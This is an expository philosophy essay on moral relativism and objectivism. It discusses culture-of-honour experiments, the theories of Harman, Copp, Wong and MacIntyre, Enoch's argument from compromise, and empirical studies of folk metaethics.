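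They tested this in 1996 with Brian Bowdle and Norbert Schwarz, using white male students at the University of Michigan. As a student walked down a narrow corridor, a man working for the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Students in a control group were left undisturbed. In the first of three experiments, with 83 students, observers judged that 85% of the insulted southerners showed more anger than amusement, against 35% of the insulted northerners. The students then completed a story in which a man makes a pass at another man's fiancée. About three-quarters of the insulted southerners ended it with violence or a threat, but most southerners in the control group did not.

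The second experiment measured two hormones in the saliva of 173 students before and after the insult: cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises with readiness for aggression. The third experiment had 148 students. After the insult, a very large man walked straight towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them, and the experimenters recorded how close the student came before stepping aside.

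| | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which he gave way | About 3 feet | About 9 feet | About 6 feet | About 6 feet |

Southerners who had not been insulted were the politest group, so southerners were not simply more aggressive. But anger and hormones are not moral judgements, since a man may lose his temper and think he was wrong to. Other evidence bears more directly on what people think is permissible. In surveys, white southern men were no more likely than others to approve of violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it in response to an insult or to defend a home. Nisbett and Cohen also sent hundreds of employers a letter from a fictitious job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a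 fight. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and had challenged him to step outside. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, the replies showed no such regional difference.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), used these findings against moral realism. They thought that northerners and southerners probably disagreed about when violence is permissible, and that ignorance of the facts or some other obvious distortion did not plausibly explain the disagreement. They presented this as a likely case of radical disagreement.

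Objectivists can explain the disagreement away in several ways. Southerners may believe that a man who ignores one insult will soon face worse. If they are wrong, the disagreement rests on a factual error. If they are right about the South, both regions might accept the same principle of self-defence and apply it in different circumstances. Pride, self-interest or anger may also distort people's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that it is hard to establish empirically that self-interest is the source of a disagreement. Some philosophers also think that emotions can help people see what matters, and they would not count the southerners' anger as an error without further argument.

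David Brink stresses another shortcoming, a lack of systematic reflection. Neither the students nor the employers had tested their opinions about honour against a range of cases, so nobody knows what they would think if they had. This is a good objection to treating the findings as proof. But if objectivists attribute every surviving disagreement to a lack of reflection, no experiment could ever count against their view.

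Later researchers have disagreed about the history behind the findings. Chu, Rivera and Loftin reanalysed county homicide figures in 2000 and concluded that they did not support the herding explanation. But Pauline Grosjean found in 2014 that southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers in the eighteenth century still had more homicide, which supports a cultural explanation. Both studies concern the causes of violence, not whether the difference in values would survive reflection.

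Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) also found differences when they read short stories about theft, violence and other offences to 322 people in ten societies. In most of the societies, people judged a deliberate offence more severely than an accidental one, but the difference varied greatly, and it was very small on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Because the stories stated what each offender intended, ignorance of the intention doesn't obviously explain this result. Other beliefs may still explain it, such as a belief on Yasawa that nobody can really know another person's mind.

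Some philosophers point instead to disagreements between philosophers. Utilitarians and Kantians have read one another's arguments and reflected on them for years, so they are less likely to have overlooked something simple. Parfit still thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people had pursued moral philosophy independently of religion for only a short time.

Objectivists could also concede that some moral questions have no objectively correct answer because the concepts involved are vague, but insist that others have one. Tersman points out, however, that competent inquirers would probably notice the vagueness and stop taking sides. Philosophers who know the facts about farmed animals still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them, and few of them think the question has no answer.

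## Can a relativist criticise the moral code of a whole society?

Suppose nearly everyone in Ana's country shares Ben's standard. They count only harm to persons and eat factory-farmed meat without guilt. Ana writes a pamphlet saying that eating it is wrong. If "wrong" means "disapproved of by one's society", her claim is false, and an opinion poll would prove it. The claim will become true if she persuades most of her neighbours, but until then anyone who believed her would be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view seems to imply that the majority is never wrong about morality and that dissidents always are.

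A related objection concerns moral progress. Prevailing standards in much of the United States permitted slavery before the Civil War but not afterwards. If prevailing standards settle what is right, slavery was permissible and later became wrong, so the country changed without correcting a mistake. It would also follow that a conqueror could make a false moral claim true by imposing new standards and waiting for people to accept them.

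Relativists can reply that people today judge the past by their own standards. Someone who values freedom and equality can call abolition progress while admitting that she cannot prove to someone who rejects those values that they are better. This position, sometimes called "ethnocentric" following Richard Rorty, allows people to criticise other societies. But a slaveholder in 1850 could have called abolition a decline and been right by his own standard. The reply also doesn't help Ana, because she is criticising her own society. She could judge it by a standard that no society accepts, but then the truth of her claim would no longer depend on a group, and her relativism would start to look like subjectivism.

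### When a code condemns what its members accept

A relativist can say that moral truth depends on a code's basic standards, whatever most people think those standards permit. Reformers often appeal to such standards. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and accused the nation of betraying them. On this account, Douglass was right about what his country's code implied and the majority was wrong, and abolition was progress because the country came to accept what its own principles already required.

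This reply works when a society falls short of its ideals, but some reformers reject the ideals. Suppose a society's basic standards assign privileges to one caste and menial work to another. Someone who condemns the caste system is not pointing out an inconsistency. Ana is in a similar position. She can tell her neighbours about infections on farms, since these harm persons, but her main claim is that the pigs' suffering matters in itself. Her country's basic standards give that suffering no weight.

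Even for slavery, the reply depends on what the country's basic standards were. Some defenders of slavery claimed that black people were not fully human, and correcting that falsehood would have undermined their case. Others may have held white supremacy as a basic principle. In that case, a relativist has to say whether the country's code included that principle or Douglass's.

Most people also belong to several groups. Suppose Ana belongs to a religious community that forbids meat, in a country that permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the choice of the relevant group is itself morally significant, and that no objective description of the world determines which group counts. A relativist might say that eating meat is wrong by one of Ana's codes and permissible by the other. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, says something similar about Antigone,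 who in Sophocles's play must either leave her brother unburied or disobey the king. If she accepts two moralities, the judgements that she ought to bury him and that she ought not to may both be true. But she still has to do one or the other, and neither morality settles which she should follow. If her own commitments settle it, the view has again moved towards subjectivism.

Another proposal is that a society's authoritative standards are those that its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. A lone dissident could then be right against an ignorant majority. But it is unclear why only members should count. If reasonable outsiders would also reject the caste system, their opinion seems relevant. Yet a standard that all reasonable people would accept is close to what objectivists wanted. A relativist therefore needs to explain what gives a code authority over the people who live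 under it, and why it has no authority over anyone else.

### Morality as a bargain

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman argues that morality rests on an implicit agreement. People are in agreement, in his sense, if each of them intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too, even if nobody has said so. Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison in mind. Likewise, he thinks an act can be wrong for someone to do only in relation to an agreement.

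Harman uses this theory to explain why most people think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. For instance, they think a doctor must not kill one patient to provide organs for five others.

1. Rich and poor people, and strong and weak ones, all benefit from a rule against harming one another, because anyone can be attacked or robbed.
2. An equally strong rule requiring people to help those in need would mainly benefit the poor and weak. The rich and strong would give most of the help and receive little.
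3. All parties therefore have reason to accept a strong rule against harm, but the rich and strong have reason to resist a strong rule about helping.
4. They compromise on a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

If this is right, the difference between the two duties comes from the unequal positions of the people who bargained over them. Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, also argues that only moral relativism can plausibly support a theory of natural rights. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, replies that Harman has given no convincing reason to abandon nonrelativistic ethics. Someone who believes in natural rights can explain the doctor's case without a bargain, by saying that the one patient has a right not to be killed and the five have no right to his organs. Even if bargaining explains why people think the duty not to harm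 is stronger, it does not show that they are right. A poor person who learned that the duty to help was weak because the rich had resisted it might reasonably conclude that it should be stronger.

Harman's theory gives reformers some common ground with their opponents. They can appeal to principles that everyone intends to follow, or to interests that would make a new agreement worthwhile. Workers who refuse to cooperate on the old terms may get better ones. But the outcome depends on what each side can offer or withhold. Pigs can do neither, so on this theory their protection depends on how much people like Ana are willing to give up for it.

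The theory also limits the people to whom a moral "ought" applies. Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect members of the "family" and despise everyone else. He has been assigned to kill a bank manager, and our moral objections would only make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man *ought* not to kill the manager, because "ought" would imply that our reasons carry some weight with him.

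Harman calls judgements about what someone ought to do, or about what it was wrong of someone to do, "inner judgements". He analyses them with a formula that has four places:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

This means roughly that, given agent *A*'s motivating attitudes *M* and considerations *C*, the best reasons support act *D*. The speaker usually shares these attitudes and assumes that her audience does too. When she does not share them, she can say so, as in "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek, but I propose to strike back."

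Harman's relativism covers only inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought to have acted differently. We can still call a hired killer a criminal, call his act wrong, and say it is terrible that such people go around killing. We can also call an institution unjust. Harman neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. So he can condemn slavery as an institution while doubting whether every slaveholder ought to have freed his slaves.

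His 1978 paper makes the test for that doubt more precise. A moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of non-moral facts, faulty or incomplete reasoning, or some non-moral mental defect such as confusion. Under this test, the demand to free his slaves applied to a slaveholder who rejected it only because he believed a falsehood about them, but not to one who knew the facts, reasoned well and still did not care.

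Harman supports this by noting that "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him. He thinks this is because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of the relevant moral considerations, rather than because the crime was so large. A similar remark about Stalin sounds less odd to him if we imagine that Stalin killed millions with great reluctance, believing that the alternative was worse. But a true statement can sound too weak, as "The Pacific is damp" does. People who call Hitler evil usually also believe that he ought to have acted differently, and Harman needs more than the odd sound of that claim to show that they are misusing "ought". His main support is the assumption, contrary to Kant, that reason alone cannot supply motives, which he does not defend there.

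It is unclear why a bargain should have authority over someone who rejects it. If a powerful minority dictated the terms, the others may have been prudent to accept them, but that hardly gives the powerful a moral claim to obedience. And if people must keep to the bargain because they agreed to it, they seem to need an earlier agreement to keep their agreements, which leads to a regress. Harman can answer that the agreement consists in people's present intentions. On this view, nobody is bound by a past promise to obey, and someone who has really given up the intention is no longer subject to the demand. This avoids the regress and releases the dissenter, but it also releases a slaveholder who has given up the intention.

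### What a society needs

For David Copp, a code's authority does not depend on whether people accept it. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, he says the point of morality is to enable people in a society to get along, cope with shared problems and cooperate so that they can meet their needs. Some codes would serve this purpose better than others. In his original theory, a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over any alternative, given its needs and its non-moral values. "Torture is wrong" is then true if the justified code contains the rule "Do not torture anyone!"

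The choice is hypothetical, and the society's existing moral opinions do not count towards it. Copp imagines a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong, although a code permitting it would best serve the society's needs. On his theory, birth control is permissible there and nearly everyone is mistaken. A reformer can therefore be right before anybody agrees with her, and can argue for her view with evidence about what people need.

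The theory remains relativist because wrongness is always relative to a society, much as weight is relative to a gravitational field. Societies in different circumstances may need different rules, but Copp thinks all societies have the same basic needs, such as maintaining their population and their system of cooperation across generations. He also thinks any justified code will require people to promote one another's basic needs, including physical survival, self-respect and friendship. He therefore expects justified codes to have much the same content. Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, argues that some acts are wrong without qualification, despite the theory's relativism.

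Slavery is a hard case for Copp's theory, because slave societies have lasted for centuries. Copp can say that a society meets its needs only by enabling its members to meet theirs, and that slavery deprives people of self-respect and often of life. This is convincing if slaves count as members. A slaveholder who regarded them as captured foreigners would deny that they do, and Copp must then explain why the society includes people whom the powerful refuse to recognise as members. He could point out that slaves take part in the society's system of cooperation, however unwillingly.

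Pigs present a different problem. Copp argues that his theory can give animals a moral status that does not derive from anyone else's, but whether pigs have that status depends on which code best serves a human society. If a code that ignored pigs' suffering served human needs just as well, Ana could not appeal to those needs to show that her neighbours were wrong.

The dissenter may also ask why she should care what her society needs. Copp's later version of the theory defines the best code as the one that enables a society to meet its needs and further its values, and no longer appeals to what it would be rational for the society to choose. He thinks this already explains morality's authority. In his view, whether it is rational for a particular person to be moral is a separate question about how moral and rational norms are related. Morality's authority does not depend on the answer, just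 as rationality's authority does not depend on whether moral people are always rational. Copp admits that this statement of his position is dogmatic and simplified.

It is still a good reply to objectivists who think an act can be wrong for someone with no motive to avoid it, since they cannot fault Copp for allowing the same thing. But the dissenter may grant that her society needs a rule and still ask why its needs should outweigh her own, or those of outsiders. If she wanted a reason that applies to everyone whatever they care about, Copp has not given her one. Replying to his critic Anton Leist in *Morality and Society*, Copp (1998) says that nobody should expect decisive arguments in this area, only a clear statement of a theory's advantages and disadvantages.

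### What morality is for

Like Copp, David Wong starts from the function of morality, but he expects more variety among the codes that fulfil it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong thinks morality exists to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing. People are fairly self-interested and have to cooperate, so any adequate morality must include a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to return good for good in some proportion. In families and other personal settings, people also develop into capable agents with a sense of who they are, so an adequate morality cannot demand complete impartiality. These constraints hold everywhere, but Wong thinks more than one morality satisfies them and different ones can be true for different societies. He calls this "pluralistic relativism".

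Wong contrasts moralities that emphasise family and community with those that emphasise individual rights. The two kinds often contain the same values but rank them differently. Suppose one country protects a newspaper's right to publish a damaging story, while another forbids publication to preserve social harmony. A citizen of the first country may disagree with the second yet find its position so reasonable that she becomes less sure hers is the only right one. Wong calls this experience "moral ambivalence" and thinks his theory explains it best.

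A reformer can use Wong's constraints to argue that a code fails to do what moralities are for. A code that served only the masters would fail, since it would neglect the flourishing of the slaves. But a defender of caste might claim that his code promotes cooperation and gives each caste its own way to flourish. The reformer could reply by showing that people in the lower caste are ill, frightened or unable to make choices about their lives. If they were healthy and content, she would need a more demanding idea of flourishing, perhaps one that included equal standing, and her opponent could say that she had taken it from her own morality. The constraints also don't settle which of two adequate moralities a society should have, and Wong leaves that to its culture.

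Wong thinks that serious moral disagreement is inevitable, so he adds another universal requirement, "accommodation". It requires people to seek peaceful, non-coercive relationships with those they disagree with, try to learn from them, and be willing to compromise. If Ana and her neighbours accepted this, she would listen to farmers who feared for their livelihoods, and they might agree to end the worst forms of confinement before anyone agreed about eating meat. Both sides could live with this result, though neither would have shown that the other's standard was mistaken.

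It is not obvious that morality's function has authority over someone who wants no part in it. The best reply is that almost nobody is in that position. Even a dissenter needs other people's cooperation, and usually wants a life in which she and those she loves can flourish. This gives her a reason to support some adequate morality and a way to criticise her society's. But it does not give her a decisive reason to obey a rule that her society could change without its members cooperating or flourishing any less. Wong can accept this, because where his universal constraints allow more than one option, he does not claim that the society's choice is the only reasonable one.

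### When one tradition solves another's problems

Alasdair MacIntyre tried to compare moralities without assuming agreement on what they are for. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that people reason within traditions, each with its own concepts and standards of argument, and that no neutral standpoint exists from which to judge them. He still rejected relativism, because he thought that one tradition could prove rationally superior to another.

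On MacIntyre's account, a tradition is in crisis when its members find, by their own standards, that they keep running into problems they cannot solve. Some of them learn to think within a rival tradition, as one might learn a second language well enough to stop translating. If they then find that the rival solves those problems and explains why their own tradition could not, they have reason to prefer it, even though they began with different standards. MacIntyre had earlier found the same pattern in science, where Galileo's physics solved problems that medieval theories could not and made it clear why they had failed.

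Suppose philosophers in Ana's country have spent generations trying to define what makes someone a person. Every definition either excludes newborn babies or includes pigs, and every attempt to fix one is arbitrary by the philosophers' own standards. Some of them study a tradition that begins with the capacity to suffer. It can explain why babies count, and it also explains that the search failed because their predecessors wanted a single property that all human beings have and no animal does, and no such property also explains why harm matters. The philosophers who study this tradition would then have a reason to take Ana's side that did not come from her standard alone.

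MacIntyre has a better answer than the others to the question of authority, because a person in such a crisis is applying standards she already accepts. But his method needs a crisis, and if the country's philosophers were satisfied with their list of persons, or had never noticed the difficulty, a rival tradition would have nothing to solve for them. Two traditions may also both have unsolved problems, with neither able to help the other. And solving problems does not guarantee humane conclusions, since a consistent defence of hierarchy might avoid difficulties that trouble a confused defence of equality. Relativists accept that MacIntyre's method may work in some cases but doubt that it will work in most.

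### Tolerance

Tolerating a practice means not interfering with it despite disapproving of it. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association argued from the relativity of values against imposing Western standards in a declaration of human rights. But relativism alone does not require tolerance, since a society's code may demand interference. (Whether people who accept relativism are in fact more tolerant is a separate, psychological question.)

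In 1984 Wong combined relativism with the principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. One example is the country that restricts its newspapers for the good of the community. If its morality is as true for its people as a rights-based morality is for their critics, facts and logic may give them no reason to accept foreign interference. The principle therefore forbids interference in more cases if relativism is true. But the requirement of tolerance comes from the principle, so this argument gives a society that rejects the principle no reason to be tolerant. Wong derived the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, but Wong thought relativists might have other grounds for accepting it.

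The principle also does not protect every local practice from outsiders. Holding slaves is itself interference, so a slaveholder would have to justify it to the slaves, even if he says that no standard he accepts would justify freeing them.

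## Should moral disputes be settled like clashes of preference, and do people treat them that way?

Wong wants people who disagree about morality to be willing to compromise. In *How Objectivity Matters*, Enoch (2010) argues that people are often right to refuse and that subjectivists cannot explain why.

### Films, tennis and dogs

In one of Enoch's examples, two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other would rather play tennis. They should take turns or toss a coin. It would be wrong for either to insist, since a preference does not matter more just because it is one's own. Under the principle Enoch calls Impartiality, people who clash only because they prefer different things should each step back from their own preference and accept an impartial solution. He also applies it to the only two doctors in a town, who are both grieving and would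 rather not work. They should share the shifts fairly.

Disputes about facts are different. Suppose the friends are driving somewhere and disagree about which road to take. If one of them is right and has better evidence, she need not settle it by flipping a coin.

Now suppose one person sees nothing wrong with causing dogs serious pain, and another thinks it is wrong. They have to agree on what to do, and one option will hurt dogs. Enoch thinks the second person may stand her ground, as she could in a dispute about the road.

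1. Suppose that moral judgements merely report preferences, like a preference for tennis.
2. Then people who disagree morally about what to do together merely have clashing preferences.
3. When preferences clash, both sides should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
4. So it is wrong to stand one's ground in the dispute about the dogs.
5. But it is not wrong to stand one's ground in that dispute.
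6. Therefore, moral judgements do not merely report preferences.

Enoch limits the argument to disputes that meet two conditions, which *On Standing One's Ground* (Sinclair 2014) sets out. Learning of the disagreement must not undermine a person's justification for her view, and standing firm must not have seriously bad consequences. If standing firm would start a war, she might have to compromise even though she was right. Enoch also grants that Impartiality has exceptions and that he has no general account of where it holds.

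Steps 3 and 5 are themselves moral claims, so a subjectivist could escape the argument by rejecting one. The lecture handout *Robust realism* (2026) points out that a determined opponent of objectivism might revise his moral views to fit his theory. He would then have to accept that a coin toss should settle whether to hurt the dogs, which is harder to believe than that his theory is false.

### Who has to answer the argument

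Enoch calls the view in step 1 "caricaturized subjectivism" and concedes that nobody holds it. He thinks the argument extends to any view on which moral truths depend on people's responses, and to expressivism. If hurting dogs is ultimately wrong because of how Ana feels about it, and her feelings are no more important than Ben's, she seems to have no right to insist. Enoch does not intend the argument to show that there are moral truths, so it does not challenge error theory.

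Subjectivists and relativists who allow for moral error have a partial answer. If Ben has misjudged his own idealised preferences or his society's code, Ana can hold to her view as she would in their disagreement about the road. But this answer does not help if they both have the facts right and their standards still differ, because they would then simply want different things again.

Expressivists can deny that moral truth depends on feelings, just as they can call manipulation wrong no matter who approves of it. Sinclair cites Blackburn's view that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims, not because of how people respond to it.

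A subjectivist might instead say that moral attitudes are special and, unlike a taste for tennis, do not call for compromise. Enoch finds this ad hoc. He says everyone already knew that people may stand by their moral views, and calling the attitudes special does not explain why they may.

### Preferences that rule out compromise

Sinclair's explanation is psychological. He describes "serious negotiating concerns", which are attitudes that a person endorses on reflection, cares about deeply, is reluctant to lose and hopes to get others to share. An environmentalist's concern for wilderness is an example. Expressivists such as Blackburn already think that moral attitudes are like this, so Sinclair did not invent the difference to answer Enoch.

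Sinclair then imagines two nations that claim the same small river island. It is central to both nations' histories, and neither has the better claim. He thinks each may refuse to settle the matter by tossing a coin, since willingness to do so would cast doubt on how much it cared. Neither has to think its own concern counts for more, because each can accept that the other may refuse too.

This explains why the person who objects to hurting dogs may stand firm. But suppose the other person is equally devoted to an experiment that hurts dogs. If depth of concern is what matters, he may stand firm too, but most people would say he may not. Sinclair can reply that he claims only that *some* deep concerns justify refusing to give way, and that an expressivist can condemn this one. Enoch's argument requires only that someone may stand her ground, so Sinclair has answered it, though he has not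 explained why only one side may.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, question step 3. If Ana wants to eat Brussels sprouts and Ben wants her to eat dog food, she need not mix in some dog food. A lacrosse fan who wants Syracuse to beat Cornell need not become neutral because someone else wants the opposite. Manne and Sobel suggest that the friends in Enoch's example should compromise because they both want, above all, to spend the afternoon together. People with a similar need to act together should also compromise over some moral questions. For example, if two rescuers can save a child only if they agree on a method, and each thinks his own is morally slightly better, they should toss a coin.

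Manne and Sobel propose that a person may stand her ground when it is important that she get her way, whether or not the dispute is moral. In one of their examples, Jack and Jill share their dinners, and Jack wants to start eating shrimp. In one version, Jill thinks shrimp are delicious but wrong to eat. In the other, she has no moral objection but finds them disgusting. Manne and Sobel think she may refuse in both, because it is important for people to have a veto over what they eat. In another example, two friends disagree about whether it is morally better to volunteer at a film society or to teach tennis to troubled young people. Manne and Sobel think these friends should compromise, because little is at stake.

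The shrimp example shows that people may sometimes stand by a mere preference. But Jill is refusing to eat something herself, while Ana also objects to what Ben eats. If Jill were only disgusted by shrimp, she would have no grounds for telling Jack not to order them in a restaurant. A subjectivist still has to explain why moral disapproval gives someone more say over what other people do. Sinclair's idea of a concern that one hopes others will share is a better start on that explanation than importance alone.

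Importance also raises a difficulty that Manne and Sobel acknowledge. Something can be important *to* someone or important in a more general sense, and a crude subjectivist may be able to appeal only to the first kind of importance. Ben's bacon may be as important to him as the pigs' suffering is to Ana.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, the book in which Enoch developed his argument, suggests another reply. Impartiality rests on the idea that everyone matters, which does not imply that every preference matters. A wish to see dogs hurt may be an "offensive taste" that deserves little or no weight. Ana can accept this and refuse to toss a coin. She judges the taste offensive by her own standard, but a subjectivist thinks all moral judgements work that way, including the judgement that the friends should take turns. Enoch's argument therefore works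 against anyone who thinks moral attitudes are just like tastes in entertainment, but other subjectivists have several ways to answer it.

### One right answer or several?

Psychologists have studied whether people think that one side of a moral dispute must be mistaken. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave students 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. Fifty Princeton undergraduates took part in the first experiment, and another 71 took part in the second, along with five students from a nearby seminary.

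In the second experiment, participants said how far they agreed with each statement and whether there could be "a correct answer" about whether it was true. The experimenters then picked some statements each participant felt strongly about, told her that somebody else disagreed, and asked what she made of this. She could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that she might be mistaken herself.

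Goodwin and Darley scored the answers from 1 to 3. A participant scored 3 if she thought both that there could be a correct answer and that someone had to be mistaken, 2 if she thought only one of these, and 1 if she thought neither. Moral statements averaged 2.60, close to the 2.70 for factual ones and well above the 1.97 for conventions and 1.43 for taste. The first experiment, which asked whether each statement was true, false or an opinion, produced a similar order. In the second, 107 of the 152 responses to moral disagreement, or 70%, scored 3. That figure counts responses, two from each participant, and covers only claims they felt strongly about.

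Participants treated some moral claims very differently from others:

| Moral claim in the second experiment | Average agreement, from 1 to 6 | Said there could be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.29 | 83% |
| Cheating in a lifeguard exam is wrong | 5.63 | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.62 | 79% |
| Giving money anonymously is good | 5.43 | 51% |
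| Stem cell research is permissible | 4.84 | 24% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.03 | 22% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.38 | 17% |

Strength of opinion does not fully explain the differences. Participants agreed slightly more strongly that anonymous giving is good than that robbing the bank is bad, but far fewer thought there could be a correct answer about giving. Only nine of the 76 gave the same answer about correctness for all eight moral claims they rated. Researchers use the term metaethical pluralism for this pattern, in which the same person treats some moral questions as objective and others not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jennifer Wright and colleagues found it in 2013 even when participants decided for themselves which issues were moral.

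People may be partly responding to how much agreement they see. In 2012 Goodwin and Darley found that participants gave more objectivist answers about an issue when they believed more people agreed on it. Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) that this can be reasonable, because consensus can be evidence that a claim is true for everyone. They also found that people who rejected universal moral truth usually still regarded very unusual moral views as mistaken, which is closer to Wong's relativism than to simple subjectivism.

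### Disputants from distant cultures

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that earlier experiments had found so much objectivism because participants imagined both sides came from their own culture. Americans might likewise say there is one right answer to whether January is a winter month, until they thought of Australia, where January is in summer.

Researchers asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York to consider two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and another individual thinks it is permissible. For some participants, this individual was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, he was a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial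 who cares mainly about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two individuals had to be mistaken.

The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A second study, with 151 students in Singapore, found the same pattern but a weaker effect. Appraiser relativists would expect this pattern, since they think two people can both be right only if their groups have different standards. But the Mamilon average was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so the students did not clearly favour relativism about another human culture.

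FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Cova and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2018. The result therefore seems reliable, but it may not show that people are relativists. Participants might have assumed that a Pentar does not understand what stabbing does to a person. *Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) changed the design, varied whether the alien could understand the harm, and found high rates of objectivism. Moody-Adams raised a similar doubt about Brandt's study of the Hopi.

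Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) distinguished whether two people disagree from whether at least one of them must be incorrect, questions that earlier researchers had tended to treat as one. When the disputants came from very different cultures, participants still tended to say that the two disagreed, but were less inclined to say that one had to be incorrect. Moore assumed that people with different opinions about whether an act is wrong must be contradicting each other. If ordinary speakers do not assume this, contextualists have less to explain.

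Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, concludes from the experiments that contextualists need not show that Ana's and Ben's claims cannot both be true, only that the two are not talking past each other. Khoo and Knobe suggest that people in such disputes are proposing incompatible norms for the conversation. Björkholm objects, much as Finlay does to the metalinguistic account, that they mistake a disagreement about abortion for one about norms. On her view, Ana and Ben can use "wrong" for different properties and still be trying to resolve the same question.

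### What the questions measure

Someone who expects a correct answer may not be an objectivist. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 83% of participants said there could be a correct answer to a question about driving on the left, and 86% said so about a red light. These figures are at least as high as those for any moral claim. But people presumably know that traffic rules depend on law and custom, so the participants may have meant only that the rules settle the matter, just as a relativist thinks a moral code settles moral questions.

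James Beebe argues in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* that researchers have almost never measured objectivism directly. Most ask whether someone in a moral disagreement must be mistaken, not whether a moral claim is objectively true. Building on Khoo and Knobe, he thinks many of the results support a form of relativism close to contextualism. John Park (2022) likewise concludes that many people, perhaps most, are relativists of some kind.

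Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright tried to design better questions. In their main study, published in 2020, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on the prevailing beliefs of their culture. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Goodwin and Darley's 70%, probably partly because the questions were different.

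Lance Bush and David Moss argued in the same year that most participants do not interpret such questions the way researchers intend. A student who calls the permissibility of abortion "an opinion" may mean that people argue about it, that she is unsure, or that she does not want to impose her view, none of which is a metaethical theory. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo report in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* (2014) that people's answers to different measures of metaethical belief are only weakly related. If the measures all captured one settled belief, the answers should be more strongly related.

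People may also choose their answers to impress others. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that taking a relativist position signals tolerance of disagreement, while taking an objectivist one signals intolerance. In their first two studies, participants judged relativists to be more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than objectivists, but thought objectivists took morality more seriously. When asked to answer in a way that would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, participants changed their answers accordingly. But merely telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. The evidence that people judge others by their metaethics is therefore stronger than the evidence that they adjust their own to be liked.

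### From common opinion to moral truth

Some philosophers have argued that objectivism is more credible because it fits what ordinary people believe. That argument is weaker if, as Sarkissian says in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, ordinary views are "woolier" than philosophers have assumed. But the fact that students in New York hesitate to correct a Pentar doesn't show that relativism is true. If there are objective moral truths, people could be wrong about whether such truths exist, as well as about what they are.

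The experiments are more relevant to theories about what people mean. Contextualists make claims about how speakers use "wrong", so evidence of how people use the word counts for or against those claims, though Finlay thinks speakers often fail to notice what their words refer to. Mackie's error theory also depends partly on the claim that ordinary moral thought aims at objective truth. If many people do not think this way about abortion, he may be right about only some moral claims. Some philosophers, including Michael Gill and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, have taken seriously the possibility that no single metaethical theory fits all moral claims.

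Enoch's argument is harder to test this way, because Goodwin and Darley asked people whether someone who disagreed with them was mistaken, not whether they would toss a coin to decide what to do. A person might think that neither side is mistaken about assisted death and still refuse to take part in an assisted death. If many people would do so, in practice they do not treat refusing to compromise as a sign of objectivity. Even if most people thought that subjectivists should always compromise, Sinclair could say that they had misunderstood what a subjectivist may care about.

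### Relativism and tolerant attitudes

Relativism does not entail tolerance, but people who accept it might still be more tolerant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some evidence that they are. Collier-Spruel and colleagues found in 2019 that accepting relativism correlates with greater tolerance, and Wright and colleagues found in 2008 and 2014 that people tend to be less tolerant about issues they regard as objective. The relativist Jesse Prinz claims that accepting relativism *makes* people more tolerant and counts this in relativism's favour.

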